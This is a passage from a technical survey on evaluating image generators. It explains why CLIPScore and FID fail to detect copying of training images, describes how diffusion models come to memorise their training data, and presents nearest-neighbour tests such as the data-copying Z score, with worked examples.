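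## CLIPScore and other CLIP-based measures: matching the prompt is not novelty

None of the scores described so far measures whether a picture matches a written prompt. If the prompt asks for a spaniel and the generator produces a flawless picture of a cat, its precision score does not fall. Researchers who work on prompted generators such as Stable Diffusion therefore add a score for how well each picture fits its prompt, usually CLIPScore.

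### How CLIP learns to pair pictures with text

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), along with a training set of 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. The developers collected the pairs by running 500,000 search queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs for each.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. During training, both networks process a batch of pairs. Small adjustments then bring each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption and push it away from those of the other captions. For an image with vector vᵢ, training raises

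exp(s·cos(cᵢ, vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s·cos(cⱼ, vᵢ))

where cᵢ is the vector of the image's own caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and s is a scaling factor. The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption. Training does the same in the other direction, picking the right image for each caption.

Suppose s is 100, and a photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the only other caption in the batch. The probability of the right caption is then 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. A difference of 0.05 is therefore large, and a well-matched pair can have a cosine of only about 0.3.

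This training does not reward CLIP for separating two photographs that fit a caption equally well. SSCD is trained to separate such photographs, which helps explain why it is so much better at finding copies.

### From judging captions to judging pictures

The score was not originally meant for image generators. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to judge captions that programs had written for existing photographs. The standard method compared each caption with several written by people, and it marked down good captions that used different words. Their score needs only the photograph and the caption:

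CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where c is the caption's vector and v is the image's. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine and rarely saw one above about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the scores to a range of roughly 0 to 1.

CLIPScore works well for this purpose. Its scores matched one set of expert ratings slightly better than those of the best earlier measure, even though that measure also used human captions. Hessel and colleagues also tested it on captions in which other researchers had swapped one noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the correct version the higher score 87.2% of the time.

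"CLIPScore: A Reference-free Evaluation Metric for Image Captioning" considers the risk of memorisation by CLIP itself, since CLIP's training data might have included the test photographs. The paper therefore repeats the comparison with 250 personal photographs that had never been online, and the score still tracked human judgement. CLIPScore includes no equivalent check for memorisation by the image generators it was later used to evaluate.

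To score a generator, researchers put the prompt in place of the caption and the generated picture in place of the photograph. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the result as a measure of how well images align with their prompts. Many papers leave out the factor of 2.5 and average the plain cosine:

CLIP score = (1/N) × Σ cos(cᵢ, gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the vector of the picture generated for prompt i. To judge by their size, the scores from Stable Diffusion below are all plain cosines.

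CLIPScore compares each generated image only with its prompt. The calculation includes no training images, so copying one affects the score only through how well the copy fits the prompt. It also doesn't compare generated images with each other, so a generator isn't penalised for returning the same image every time it receives a given prompt. The Inception Score at least compares each image's predicted labels with the batch average.

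Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, collected 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a single training image, whatever random noise it starts from. They measured the variety of the outputs with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, which is 0 for identical images. Across ten random starts, the average LPIPS was only 0.04.

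Stable Diffusion pads short prompts with repeated end-of-text markers, and Kim and No found that these repeats help trigger the copies. Replacing them with exclamation marks largely removed the copies and restored variety, with SSCD similarity to the original output falling to 0.14 and LPIPS rising to 0.64. The CLIP score was 0.32, the same as after a much smaller change that left the copies almost intact, with an SSCD similarity of 0.95.

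### A program that only looks things up

A program could store every training image with its caption. Given a prompt, it would return the image whose caption vector is closest to the prompt's. The table uses invented numbers to show how it might do on the prompt "a spaniel running on a beach".

| Output | Cosine with the prompt | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Stored photograph, captioned "wet spaniel running along the beach" | 0.32 | 0.80 |
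| New picture of a spaniel running on a beach | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| New picture of a spaniel, with no beach | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The program scores the same as the good generator and higher than the mediocre one, although it generates nothing. If the test prompts are themselves training captions, it returns the photograph paired with each caption.

It can do better still by ignoring the captions and comparing the prompt directly with every stored image. Its cosine is then

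max over training images t of cos(c, t)

and no other way of choosing from the training set can beat this. Adding images to the training set can raise the maximum but never lower it. A program of this kind therefore tends to score better as training sets grow, and Stable Diffusion's had more than two billion images.

In *MemBench*, Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) tried something very similar with a real search engine. The benchmark contains prompts that make diffusion models reproduce training images, including 3,000 for the first version of Stable Diffusion. On these prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a CLIP score of 0.273. The pictures that Google's image search returned for the same prompts scored 0.310.

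The search results also had low SSCD similarity to the memorised images, at 0.088 compared with 0.641 for Stable Diffusion's closest output per prompt. Hong and colleagues reasonably use these values as a target for methods that reduce memorisation, because they show that a picture can fit the prompt without being the memorised one. But low similarity to one known training image is not evidence of novelty. Every search result was an existing picture, and some may well have been in Stable Diffusion's training set, which also came from the web.

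### What Stable Diffusion's copies score

Research on memorised prompts gives SSCD and CLIP scores side by side, so it is possible to check how the two are related. Much of it uses a list of 500 prompts that Ryan Webster published in 2023. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, describe three kinds of copying on this list:

- The output matches the training image that belongs to the prompt.
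- The output matches a training image that belongs to a different caption.
- The output partly resembles a training image but may have other colours or another style. This is a template copy.

In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) kept only prompts whose output had an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the training image, and scored exact copies and template copies separately. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, exact copies had a CLIP score of 0.346 and template copies 0.219. Images generated from ordinary training captions, which are generally not copies, scored 0.299. Copies can therefore score well above or well below ordinary outputs, so no cut-off on the CLIP score would pick them out.

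The exact copies score high because the caption was written for that same picture. The template copies probably score low because the model reproduces a layout but not the details in the prompt. Hong and colleagues found that such layouts often exist on the web in over 100 versions with different colours, and one of their examples is a carpet sold in shops. If a prompt names a particular rug and the model returns the standard product photograph with another pattern, SSCD will still find a strong match, but the picture will not fit the prompt. Kim and No add that some of Webster's prompts produce degraded images or pictures that belong to another prompt.

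Several groups have tried to stop the copying without retraining the model, mostly by weakening the influence of the words that trigger it. For instance, Lian, Cai and colleagues suppress a few of the components through which the prompt affects the picture (*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, 2026). The table gives scores before and after such changes. Zhao and colleagues' rows show their method at the setting with the least copying, and MemBench's row shows Wen and colleagues' method at its strongest setting.

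| Source and prompts | Stable Diffusion version | SSCD, before → after | CLIP score, before → after | CLIP score, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, exact copies | 1.4 | 0.875 → 0.079 | 0.346 → 0.266 | 0.299 |
| Zhao and colleagues, template copies | 1.4 | 0.776 → 0.517 | 0.219 → 0.186 | 0.299 |
| Zhao and colleagues, template copies | 2.0 | 0.735 → 0.193 | 0.215 → 0.183 | 0.323 |
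| Hong and colleagues, MemBench | 1.4 | 0.641 → 0.096 | 0.273 → 0.242 | 0.321 |
| Lian and colleagues, Webster's list | 1.4 | 0.512 → 0.158 | 0.301 → 0.259 | not given |
| Lian and colleagues, a list of 219 prompts | 2.0 | 0.631 → 0.266 | 0.295 → 0.273 | not given |

The CLIP score got worse in every row as copying fell. Someone who saw only the CLIP scores would conclude that each change had damaged the model.

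These amounts do not show how much copying inflates the CLIP score. The methods work by loosening the connection between prompt and picture, so the match would probably get worse even if copying had no effect on the score. Zhao and colleagues also accepted settings that lost up to 15% of a baseline CLIP score, and the settings with the least copying tend to be close to that limit.

When Zhao and colleagues instead chose the setting with the best CLIP score, the SSCD of the exact copies fell to 0.206 and their CLIP score fell to 0.299, the same as for ordinary prompts. The new pictures matched their prompts as well as the model's pictures usually do, but their CLIP scores were still clearly lower than those of the copies. For template copies from version 2.0, the same choice reduced SSCD from 0.735 to 0.558 and raised the CLIP score from 0.215 to 0.235.

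Lian and colleagues' experiments show most clearly that copying and CLIP score can change separately. The prompt affects the image at 16 layers of the network. Suppressing its influence at the first four layers reduced SSCD, a measure of copying, to 0.158 and left a CLIP score of 0.259. Suppressing it at the other twelve reduced copying less, to an SSCD of 0.218, but the CLIP score fell to 0.193.

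CLIP scores are also hard to compare between papers. Zhao et al. and Lian et al. both ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on all 500 of Webster's prompts and found nearly the same amount of copying, with SSCD scores of 0.524 and 0.512. But their CLIP scores were 0.257 and 0.301, possibly because they used different versions of CLIP. This gap is about as large as the gap in CLIP score between exact copies and ordinary outputs.

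In Zhao and colleagues' test, FID for the exact copies did improve as copying fell, from 243 to 158. This is probably because a memorised prompt keeps producing the same picture, and FID penalises missing variety.

### CLIP features in place of Inception's

Researchers also use CLIP without prompts, as a feature network for comparing generated images with real ones. The simplest method keeps FID's formula but replaces the Inception features with CLIP's. According to *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023), Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed this in 2022 because patterns that resemble ImageNet classes strongly influence FID.

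Replacing Inception-v3 features with CLIP features can reverse a ranking. Among the models compared in *BRICS* (2023), Projected GAN had the best FID and Inception Score but the worst Fréchet distance on CLIP features. CLIP features can therefore expose a model whose good FID depends on peculiarities of Inception-v3. But a small set of vectors could still get a perfect score. With the 512-feature version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used, 513 suitably chosen vectors would be enough, even fewer than with Inception-v3.

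Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, replaced the formula as well. They object that Inception-v3 represents the varied content of modern generators poorly, that FID wrongly assumes a normal distribution, and that it needs too many images. Their alternative is CMMD, which applies a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy to CLIP features. It combines the same three averages as KID, over generated, real and mixed pairs, but measures the similarity of two vectors differently:

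k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² )

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarity k is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones.

KID compares only the first three moments, but this similarity depends on all of them. With unlimited images, CMMD is therefore 0 only if the real and generated features have identical distributions. The single-feature generator that outputs only −1 and +1 had a perfect FID and KID against a standard normal distribution. With σ = 1, the new formula gives that generator 0.044 and a normal distribution shifted by 0.1 gets 0.002, so the shifted distribution now correctly ranks as the closer match.

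An exact copy of the reference distribution still gets 0, and a held-out reference set barely helps. Let A be the average similarity of two different real images. A copying baseline with N training images draws the same image twice with probability 1/N, and the similarity of that pair is 1. The average over pairs of generated images is therefore A + (1 − A)/N, while the other two averages are A, so that

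expected CMMD = (1 − A)/N

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this is at most 0.00002, and a perfect generator's expected score is 0.

A CLIP-based measure can score a memorised image higher than a new one. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* lists CLIP-I, the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of generated and real images. If the real image is one the model trained on, an exact copy scores 1, the maximum, and any new picture with a different vector scores lower.

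Reporting several of these measures together doesn't help detect copying. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), which presents a faster way to run diffusion models, reports FID, CMMD, the CLIP score and ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences between generated images. None of the four measures novelty. This hardly matters when comparing two ways of running the same model, but these scores would not be enough to show that a new model had learned to make new images.

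CLIP's features also have limits outside everyday photographs. *M3-Score* (2026), a proposal for judging generated medical scans, argues that these features lack the specialist knowledge needed to assess anatomy and disease. It treats fidelity, memorisation and coverage separately.

### Prompts unlike any training caption

A look-up program can only return stored images, so an obvious way to test generalisation is with prompts that no stored image fits. For "a zebra playing chess in a lighthouse", the program might return a zebra on grass or a chessboard on a table. A picture of the whole scene should have a higher CLIP score.

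One can make this test more precise by searching the training set for each prompt. If a generated picture g satisfies

cos(c, g) > max over training images t of cos(c, t)

then it cannot be an exact copy, because an exact copy would be one of the images on the right-hand side. Hong and colleagues' comparison comes close to this, with the web in place of the training set, and there Stable Diffusion scored below the search results. But their prompts were ones that trigger copying, so the result says little about unusual requests.

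Passing the test would be evidence against simple look-up, but the test would miss several kinds of failure. A stored photograph with slightly altered pixels could score higher than the original, because an image can be adjusted to raise its score from a particular network, as the noise images with an Inception Score of 986 showed. A collage could also pass. If a model pasted a stored zebra beside a stored chessboard, the combination would be new and would fit the prompt, but Somepalli and colleagues would count each object as replicated content.

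CLIP is also unreliable on the prompts that would make the test demanding. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) finds that CLIPScore has difficulty distinguishing captions that share most of their words but mean very different things. "A dog chasing a zebra" and "a zebra chasing a dog" are captions of this kind. A memorised photograph with the right animals in the wrong roles might score nearly as well as a correct new picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 adds to the problem because it encodes its prompts with CLIP's text network, so the generator and the score may both fail to distinguish the same sentences.

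A prompt that is absent from the training data can still produce a copy of a training image. To build MemBench, Hong and colleagues searched for prompts that trigger memorised images, without using any training captions. They started with a row of blanks, let a language model suggest words, and favoured words that made the prompt's influence on the picture unusually strong, which is a sign of memorisation. They also reworded trigger prompts they already had. The resulting 3,000 prompts lead to only 151 memorised images, about 20 prompts for each.

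A model can compose new scenes for some prompts and copy training images for others. In Zhao and colleagues' test, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average SSCD of only 0.074 on 200 ordinary training captions. Its CLIPScore on MemBench's everyday prompts was 0.321, well above its score on the trigger prompts. A test on unusual prompts might correctly show that it can generalise, but the model still returns the same portrait of Ann Graham Lotz almost every time it receives the right caption.

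## A diffusion model that turns from new images to copies while FID barely notices

A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise added to training images, and this task does not reward it for generating new images. A network that performed the task perfectly would output only training images.

### Why a perfect fit produces copies

Predicting the noise amounts to guessing the clean image, because subtracting the noise leaves the clean image. Suppose there are n training images, x₁ to xₙ, and the noise has standard deviation σ. For a noisy image x, the guess with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of the training images:

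x̂ = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The weights add up to 1, and the training images closest to x get the largest. When the noise is heavy, many images have similar weights and the guess is a blur of them. As the noise fades, the guess comes to depend only on the nearest training image (Sterling, Bugallo and Tirer, 2026, *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics*), so generation ends on a training image.

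Put another way, the perfect solution describes a blurred version of the training points:

p_σ(x) = (1/n) Σ N(x; xᵢ, σ²I)

Perfect training would place a bell curve of width σ on every training image, and the curves would narrow to the images themselves as σ approaches zero. The result would be almost exactly Theis and colleagues' imaginary model, which has a very narrow bell curve on each training image.

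For a small example, let the true distribution be a standard normal and the training set just the two numbers −1 and +1. The best guess for a noisy value x is then tanh(x/σ²), whereas someone who knew the true distribution would guess x/(1 + σ²). For x = 0.5:

| Noise (σ) | Best guess from the training set | Best guess from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

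When little noise is left, a sample at 0.5 should stay roughly there, but the perfectly trained model moves it to +1. The model ends up generating only −1 and +1, which gives it an FID of 0 against a standard normal.

A classifier can fit every training label and still label unseen images well. Marion and Wu argue that this is why theories of generalisation built for classifiers don't carry over to diffusion models. A diffusion model makes new images only because its training falls short of the optimum. The network may be too small to store the training set, its architecture may favour smoother solutions, or training may stop before reaching the optimum.

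### How long copying takes

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long copying takes to begin. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces, reduced to 32 × 32 grey pixels. At regular intervals they generated 10,000 images and computed FID against 10,000 held-out faces. They counted an image as a copy if its pixel distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

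FID reached a low level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared later, after about 300 steps per training image, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and nearly 10 million for 32,768. When a network was trained on 1,024 faces, none of its images were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were after 1.62 million.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportional relationship in much larger networks, with about half a billion parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. It also held for models that generate text and for Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on small sets of captioned images. Using results from training sets of up to 2,048 images, they predicted when copying would begin for a set of 16,384, with an error of 12%.

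They explain it by analysing a simplified network. In the blurred distribution above, each of n training images carries 1/n of the total weight. The pull towards any one image matters only for inputs very close to it, so the network learns that pull at a rate proportional to 1/n. It learns features that all the images share, such as the layout of a face, at a rate that doesn't depend on n. The larger the training set, therefore, the longer the period in which the network has learned what faces look like but has not yet memorised individual photographs.

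One of their experiments supports this account directly. They trained two models on sets of 2,048 celebrity faces with no images in common and started both from the same random noise. Early in training, the two models produced nearly identical faces. Once copying began, each model's faces became more like those in its own training set.

At 300 steps per image, a model trained on two billion images would start copying after 600 billion steps. The number of steps per image varies greatly. When Favero and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further, copying began after about one step per image, which would still mean two billion steps for a training set of that size. Marion and Wu conclude that such training times exceed any reasonable budget, and that the question of why large models don't generally memorise is largely settled.

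The researchers disagree about how batch size, the number of images the network processes in each step, affects when copying begins. Favero and colleagues find that the number of steps determines when it begins, regardless of how often the network sees each image. Marion and Wu find that doubling the batch size halves the number of steps before copying begins. If Marion and Wu are right, large batches make copying start after fewer steps, and estimates based on steps alone are too optimistic about how long large models can train before they copy.

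More importantly, the relationship describes typical images, but Stable Diffusion does copy some of its two billion training images. By Favero and colleagues' reasoning, a photograph that occurs 1,000 times in the training set carries 1,000 times the weight of one that occurs once, so the network should learn it about 1,000 times sooner. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes a model trained on CIFAR-10 with some images deliberately duplicated. The model copied those images but apparently not the ones that occurred only once.

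Even when a training set contains no duplicates, a diffusion model can memorise some examples before others. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on distinct artificial strings of symbols. The models memorised strings made of common parts first.

### FID as copying sets in

Marion and Wu wanted to watch a model pass from good new images to copies, which meant finding a training set small enough for copying to begin within a practical budget. They trained networks on the first 2,048 to 16,384 images of CIFAR-10 and kept 5,120 test images for comparison. During training they tracked four quantities:

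- the error in predicting noise, or loss, on training and held-out images
- FID against each of the two sets
- the sliced Wasserstein distance to each set, which compares Inception features along random directions, as MIND does
- the share of generated images with an SSCD similarity above 0.6 to some training image

Marion and Wu had expected FID to fall while the model learned and to rise once copying began. In their main example, with 2,048 training images, FID instead fell, rose and then fell again, as did the sliced Wasserstein distance. The share of copies kept rising once it had started to rise. Marion and Wu measure a model's best fidelity only over the period before copying, which suggests that the second fall overlaps with copying. A falling FID could therefore mean better new images early in training and more copies later.

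The second fall appeared against both the training and the held-out images, and Marion and Wu saw little or no difference between the two distances throughout the run. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because it should improve the match with the training images and worsen the match with the held-out ones. Marion and Wu also split the loss by noise level to test whether the network learns coarse structure before fine detail, but found nothing that matched the second fall. The cause is unknown, and the second fall did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

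Other experiments show mixed results for FID. In Bonnaire and colleagues' runs, it stayed mostly flat after the early improvement, though Marion and Wu point out a similar second fall in the run with 1,024 faces. Sterling and colleagues compared standard diffusion with versions that add variables resembling velocity and acceleration to the noising process. After two million steps on 2,048 faces, all the models had nearly equal FIDs. But most of the samples shown from the standard model are close or exact copies, while those from the most elaborate version mostly are not.

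FID did react in Favero and colleagues' experiment, which trained a model on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. It fell to 5.4 just before copying began, then gradually rose. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), which reports the same experiment, attributes the rise to a loss of variety. The test was more sensitive than Marion and Wu's because it compared 32,768 generated images with all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of which the model had never seen. Only about 1% of the generated images counted as copies by the end of training, so the rise probably reflected a broader loss of variety in the output.

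FID rises sharply when a few stored images dominate the output. In *From Modes to Memories*, the model trained with duplicates had an FID of 26.46 when the copies were included and 4.70 when they were left out, compared with 3.90 for a model trained without duplicates.

Copies can improve FID when they are spread over many training images. In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 4,096 faces, and 8.8% of its outputs were copies. When they removed the copies from the batch, FID against the training set worsened from 54.89 to 59.60. Matching the training set may not explain the whole difference, because the copies may also have been the model's most realistic images.

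### Would a held-out reference set help?

Computing FID against held-out images instead of the training images is not enough to detect copying, since the copying baseline also gets a good FID on held-out CIFAR-10 images. Defenders of FID commonly propose this change. A more careful version of their proposal is to compute FID against both sets and look at the gap, because a model that copies should be closer to its training images than to unseen ones.

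Marion and Wu argue from the triangle inequality that this gap has to be small. The direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third, so if the training and held-out sets are close together, a generated batch must be about equally far from both.

FID is a squared distance and does not obey the inequality. Take three bell curves with the same width and means of 0, 1 and 2. The FID from the first to the second is 1, and so is the FID from the second to the third, but the FID from the first to the third is 4, which is more than 1 + 1. The square root of FID does obey it, so for generated images G, training images T and held-out images H,

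|√FID(G, T) − √FID(G, H)| ≤ √FID(T, H)

The copying baseline's images are random draws from the CIFAR-10 training set, so its held-out FID of 5.63 is a reasonable estimate of FID(T, H). The two square roots can then differ by at most √5.63, or about 2.37.

That limit is loose. Gulrajani and colleagues' GAN had an FID of 38.6 against the training set. The square root of 38.6 is 6.21, so the square root of the GAN's held-out FID could lie anywhere between 3.84 and 8.58, which corresponds to a held-out FID between about 15 and 74. The measured value was also 38.6. Since the inequality allows a much larger gap, the near-equality that Marion and Wu observed experimentally needs another explanation.

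The batch sizes may be part of the explanation. The researchers generated as many images as there were in the reference set, which in their main example was 2,048 for the training images and 5,120 for the held-out ones. By Chen's measurements, two batches of real CIFAR-10 photographs would have an FID of about 24 at the first size and about 10 at the second. The smaller batch therefore raises the FID against the training set, which could have hidden some of the copies' advantage there.

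The gap between training and held-out FID is informative when FID is low. An exact copy of the training set has a training FID of 0, so its held-out FID equals FID(T, H) and the gap is as wide as the inequality allows. The table shows three generators on CIFAR-10, including Ho and colleagues' diffusion model, whose scores of 3.17 and 5.24 come from a separate paper.

| Generator | √FID, training set | √FID, held-out set | Gap |
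|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 6.21 | 6.21 | 0.00 |
| Diffusion model | 1.78 | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Copying baseline | 0.71 | 2.37 | 1.66 |

The copying baseline clearly stands out, although its held-out FID is almost the same as the diffusion model's. A researcher who saw both of the baseline's FIDs would have good reason to look for copies.

The diffusion model's smaller gap may exist only because CIFAR-10 has fewer test images than training images. In Chen's experiments, the FID between two equal batches of real photographs is roughly 50,000 divided by the batch size, with each batch contributing about half. By this rule, a perfect generator's 50,000 images would score about 1 against the 50,000 training images and about 3 against the 10,000 test images. That difference of about 2 points is close to the diffusion model's gap of 2.07.

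Even when the training and held-out sets are the same size, the gap between a copier's two FIDs shrinks as the sets grow, because it comes entirely from chance differences between them. By the same rule, the gap would be about 1 point with 50,000 images in each set, 0.05 with a million and 0.000025 with two billion.

A model's own errors can easily be larger than that. Suppose that, on a single feature, the training images have a mean of 0, the held-out images have a mean of 0.1, and all sets of images, including the generated ones, have the same spread. A copier has an FID of 0 against the training set and 0.01 against the held-out set. A poor generator with a mean of −1 has FIDs of 1 and 1.21. It has copied nothing, yet its gap is 21 times as large, only because its mean happens to be closer to that of the training images. With a mean of +1, its FIDs would be 1 and 0.81, and the gap would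 be negative. With thousands of features, these chance effects partly cancel, but they matter more as the model gets worse and the two sets get closer. The gap is therefore most useful for a strong model trained on a small set, and almost useless for a model like Stable Diffusion.

### Held-out loss and when to stop

Held-out loss detects memorisation much more reliably than FID because it measures the network's error on particular unseen images. In the example with two training points, −1 and +1, take an unseen value of 0.5 at a noise level of 0.3, and suppose the noise added to it happens to be zero. The perfectly trained model predicts 1.00, a squared error of 0.25. The best prediction under the true distribution is 0.46, a squared error of less than 0.002. The model's predictions for its own training points are almost perfect, so its training and held-out losses diverge.

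In the image experiments, the training and held-out losses fell together at first, but later the held-out loss rose while the training loss kept falling. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the losses separated before the first copies appeared, because the network has to overfit further before its outputs reproduce training images. The separation therefore gives some warning of copies, though not of the earlier phase that Garnier-Brun and colleagues identified.

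Held-out loss works much less well as a measure of image quality. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the effect of a prompt or class label, makes images look better but worsens the model's likelihood. In Marion and Wu's main run, the training loss was also low during a period when the generated images were far from the true distribution. They say researchers rely on FID because of this weak link between loss and visual quality.

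Held-out loss and FID are more useful together. The point where held-out loss separates from training loss can set the latest acceptable stopping point, and FID can then help to choose among the versions of the model saved before it. Choosing by FID alone would have worked in Favero and colleagues' experiment, where the best score came just before copying. In Bonnaire and colleagues' runs, the flat FID curve would have given little guidance, and in Marion and Wu's, the second fall in FID could have led to choosing a model that copies.

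Marion and Wu found several ways to get better images before copying begins. Larger training sets improved the best sliced Wasserstein distance and delayed copying. Larger networks also improved it but started copying sooner. Smaller batches and higher learning rates helped too, so a model can improve without longer training.

Stopping training on time requires a held-out set that represents the true distribution well, and Sterling and colleagues warn that a biased set makes it hard to judge when to stop. For a very large model, the overall training and held-out losses may also never diverge, because a few heavily duplicated photographs barely affect an average over billions of images, so researchers have to look for those copies individually.

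A model stopped before it starts copying may still not follow the true distribution. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found an intermediate phase, before models reproduce whole examples, in which they produce common parts of the training data too often. They first saw this in the artificial strings, where they could count every part exactly, and then confirmed it in models trained on images. A model stopped in this phase makes new images, but they are blander and more alike than real ones.

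## Measures built to separate copying from learning

Most measures designed to detect copying use three sets of images: the training images, held-out images from the same source, and the generated images. The held-out images show how close a new photograph normally is to the training set, a baseline that MiFID lacked.

### Ranking distances to the training set

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta built a test on this idea in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*. For every generated image and every held-out image x, a program finds the nearest training image and records the squared distance to it in a feature space:

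d(x) = min over training images t of ‖x − t‖²

Let Δ be the probability that a randomly chosen generated image is farther from the training set than a randomly chosen held-out image. If the generator has learned the true distribution, Δ is ½, because either image is equally likely to be the farther one. Copying pushes Δ below ½, and images unlike any real photograph push it above.

Suppose four held-out images have distances of 0.20, 0.24, 0.31 and 0.35, and four generated images have distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.28. The generated image is farther in only two of the 16 possible generated and held-out pairs, since 0.28 exceeds 0.20 and 0.24. This count is called U, and a perfect generator would average 8. With large sets, it is quicker to sort all the distances and add up the ranks of the generated images. Here the ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12. Subtracting the lowest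 possible total, 10, gives 2 again.

The Z score expresses the shortfall in standard deviations:

Z = (U − mn/2) / √( mn(m + n + 1)/12 )

where m is the number of generated images and n the number of held-out ones. In the example, Z is (2 − 8)/√12, or −1.73. That could still be luck, since 4 of the 70 possible orderings of eight images give a U of 2 or less. If the same pattern held with 40 images in each set, Z would be −5.77, which is very unlikely to be chance.

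A generator may copy one kind of image and draw another kind badly, so Meehan and colleagues also divide the feature space into regions by clustering the training images. They compute Z in each region and average the results:

C_T = Σ P(c)Z(c) / Σ P(c)

where P(c) is the share of held-out images in region c, and the sums leave out regions with too few generated images. For one model trained on handwritten digits, Z was −8.54 in one region, which indicates copying, and +3.30 in another, where the digits were farther from the training set than real ones.

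### The two moons

To test whether existing methods could detect copying, Meehan and colleagues drew 2,000 training points and 1,000 held-out points from two interlocking crescents in the plane. Their generator placed a bell curve on every training point, like the hypothetical model of Theis and colleagues. The width of the curves controls how closely the generator copies. At a width of 0.001, it practically repeats its training points. A width of about 0.13 gives the held-out points their highest likelihood, and a width of 10 blurs the crescents beyond recognition.

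Four existing methods were tested on 1,000 generated points at each width. The Fréchet distance, the cluster-based version of precision and recall, and a method that counts the points in each region all gave practically the same result from the best width down to near-exact copying. The fourth, a nearest-neighbour test, reacted only mildly to the copying.

The nearest-neighbour test pools equal numbers of training and generated points, then gives each point the label of its nearest neighbour, either training or generated. With a perfect generator, half the labels are correct. If every training point has a copy beside it, each point's nearest neighbour is of the opposite type, so every label is wrong. But because the numbers must be equal, a test with 1,000 generated points leaves out half of the 2,000 training points, and the original of a copied point is often missing. With handwritten digits,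 the test used only 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, and the models that copied most came closest to the ideal result of one half.

C_T does not have this problem, because it searches the whole training set for every generated point. It was close to 0 at the best width and fell sharply as the curves narrowed. It was less exact on the digits, where its score for the best-fitting model indicated slight overfitting.

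A test that uses the training, generated and held-out sets can still miss copying. Meehan and colleagues also tried a test that computes the maximum mean discrepancy, the kind of distance behind KID and CMMD, from the training set to the generated points and from the training set to the held-out points. Both distances stayed near zero at every width up to the best one, so the test could not distinguish near-exact copies from the output of a well-fitted model. It has the same weakness as the gap between a model's two FIDs, because it compares whole sets. C_T instead compares each generated image with the one training image it might have copied.

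### Reading a Z score

*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (Pu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Z score to 3D shape generators. It illustrates the score with two generated sets of points, one placed close to training points drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution and the other drawn afresh from the same distribution. Their Fréchet distances to the training set are nearly equal, at 0.11 for the near-copies and 0.10 for the fresh points, but their Z scores are −3.74 and −0.04.

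A Z score measures the strength of the evidence for copying, not the amount of copying, because it grows with the number of images. With n images in each set,

Z ≈ (Δ − ½)√(6n)

Pu and colleagues tested one chair generator that had a Z of −7.02 with 100 shapes in each set. By this formula, a generated chair was farther from the training set than a held-out chair in only 21% of pairs. An image generator in the same study had a Z of −8.71 with 2,500 images in each set, which corresponds to 43% of pairs. Its score is more extreme, but its percentage is much closer to the ideal of 50%. Pu and colleagues therefore compare Z scores only when the sets are the same size. They also compare only models of similar quality, since bad shapes, as well as original ones, can produce a positive Z.

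The result depends even more on how the test measures distance. The score of −8.71 used SSCD, a network trained to recognise copies. When Pu and colleagues used DINOv2 on the same image generator, Z was +8.58, which would suggest that it doesn't copy at all. They had rendered its training images from 3D models and prompted it with the captions of those images. With SSCD, the training image nearest to a generated one was the one whose caption was the prompt in 68% of cases. With DINOv2 the figure was still 53%, so the test using DINOv2 probably missed real copying. The SSCD score may overstate copying, however, because prompting with training captions draws a model towards its training images even if it can generalise.

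A model that copies could evade the test, as it could evade MiFID, by degrading its copies until they were as far from the originals as held-out images are. The test could also wrongly flag a model as copying if it produces only typical images, as in Majhi and Bagchi's example.

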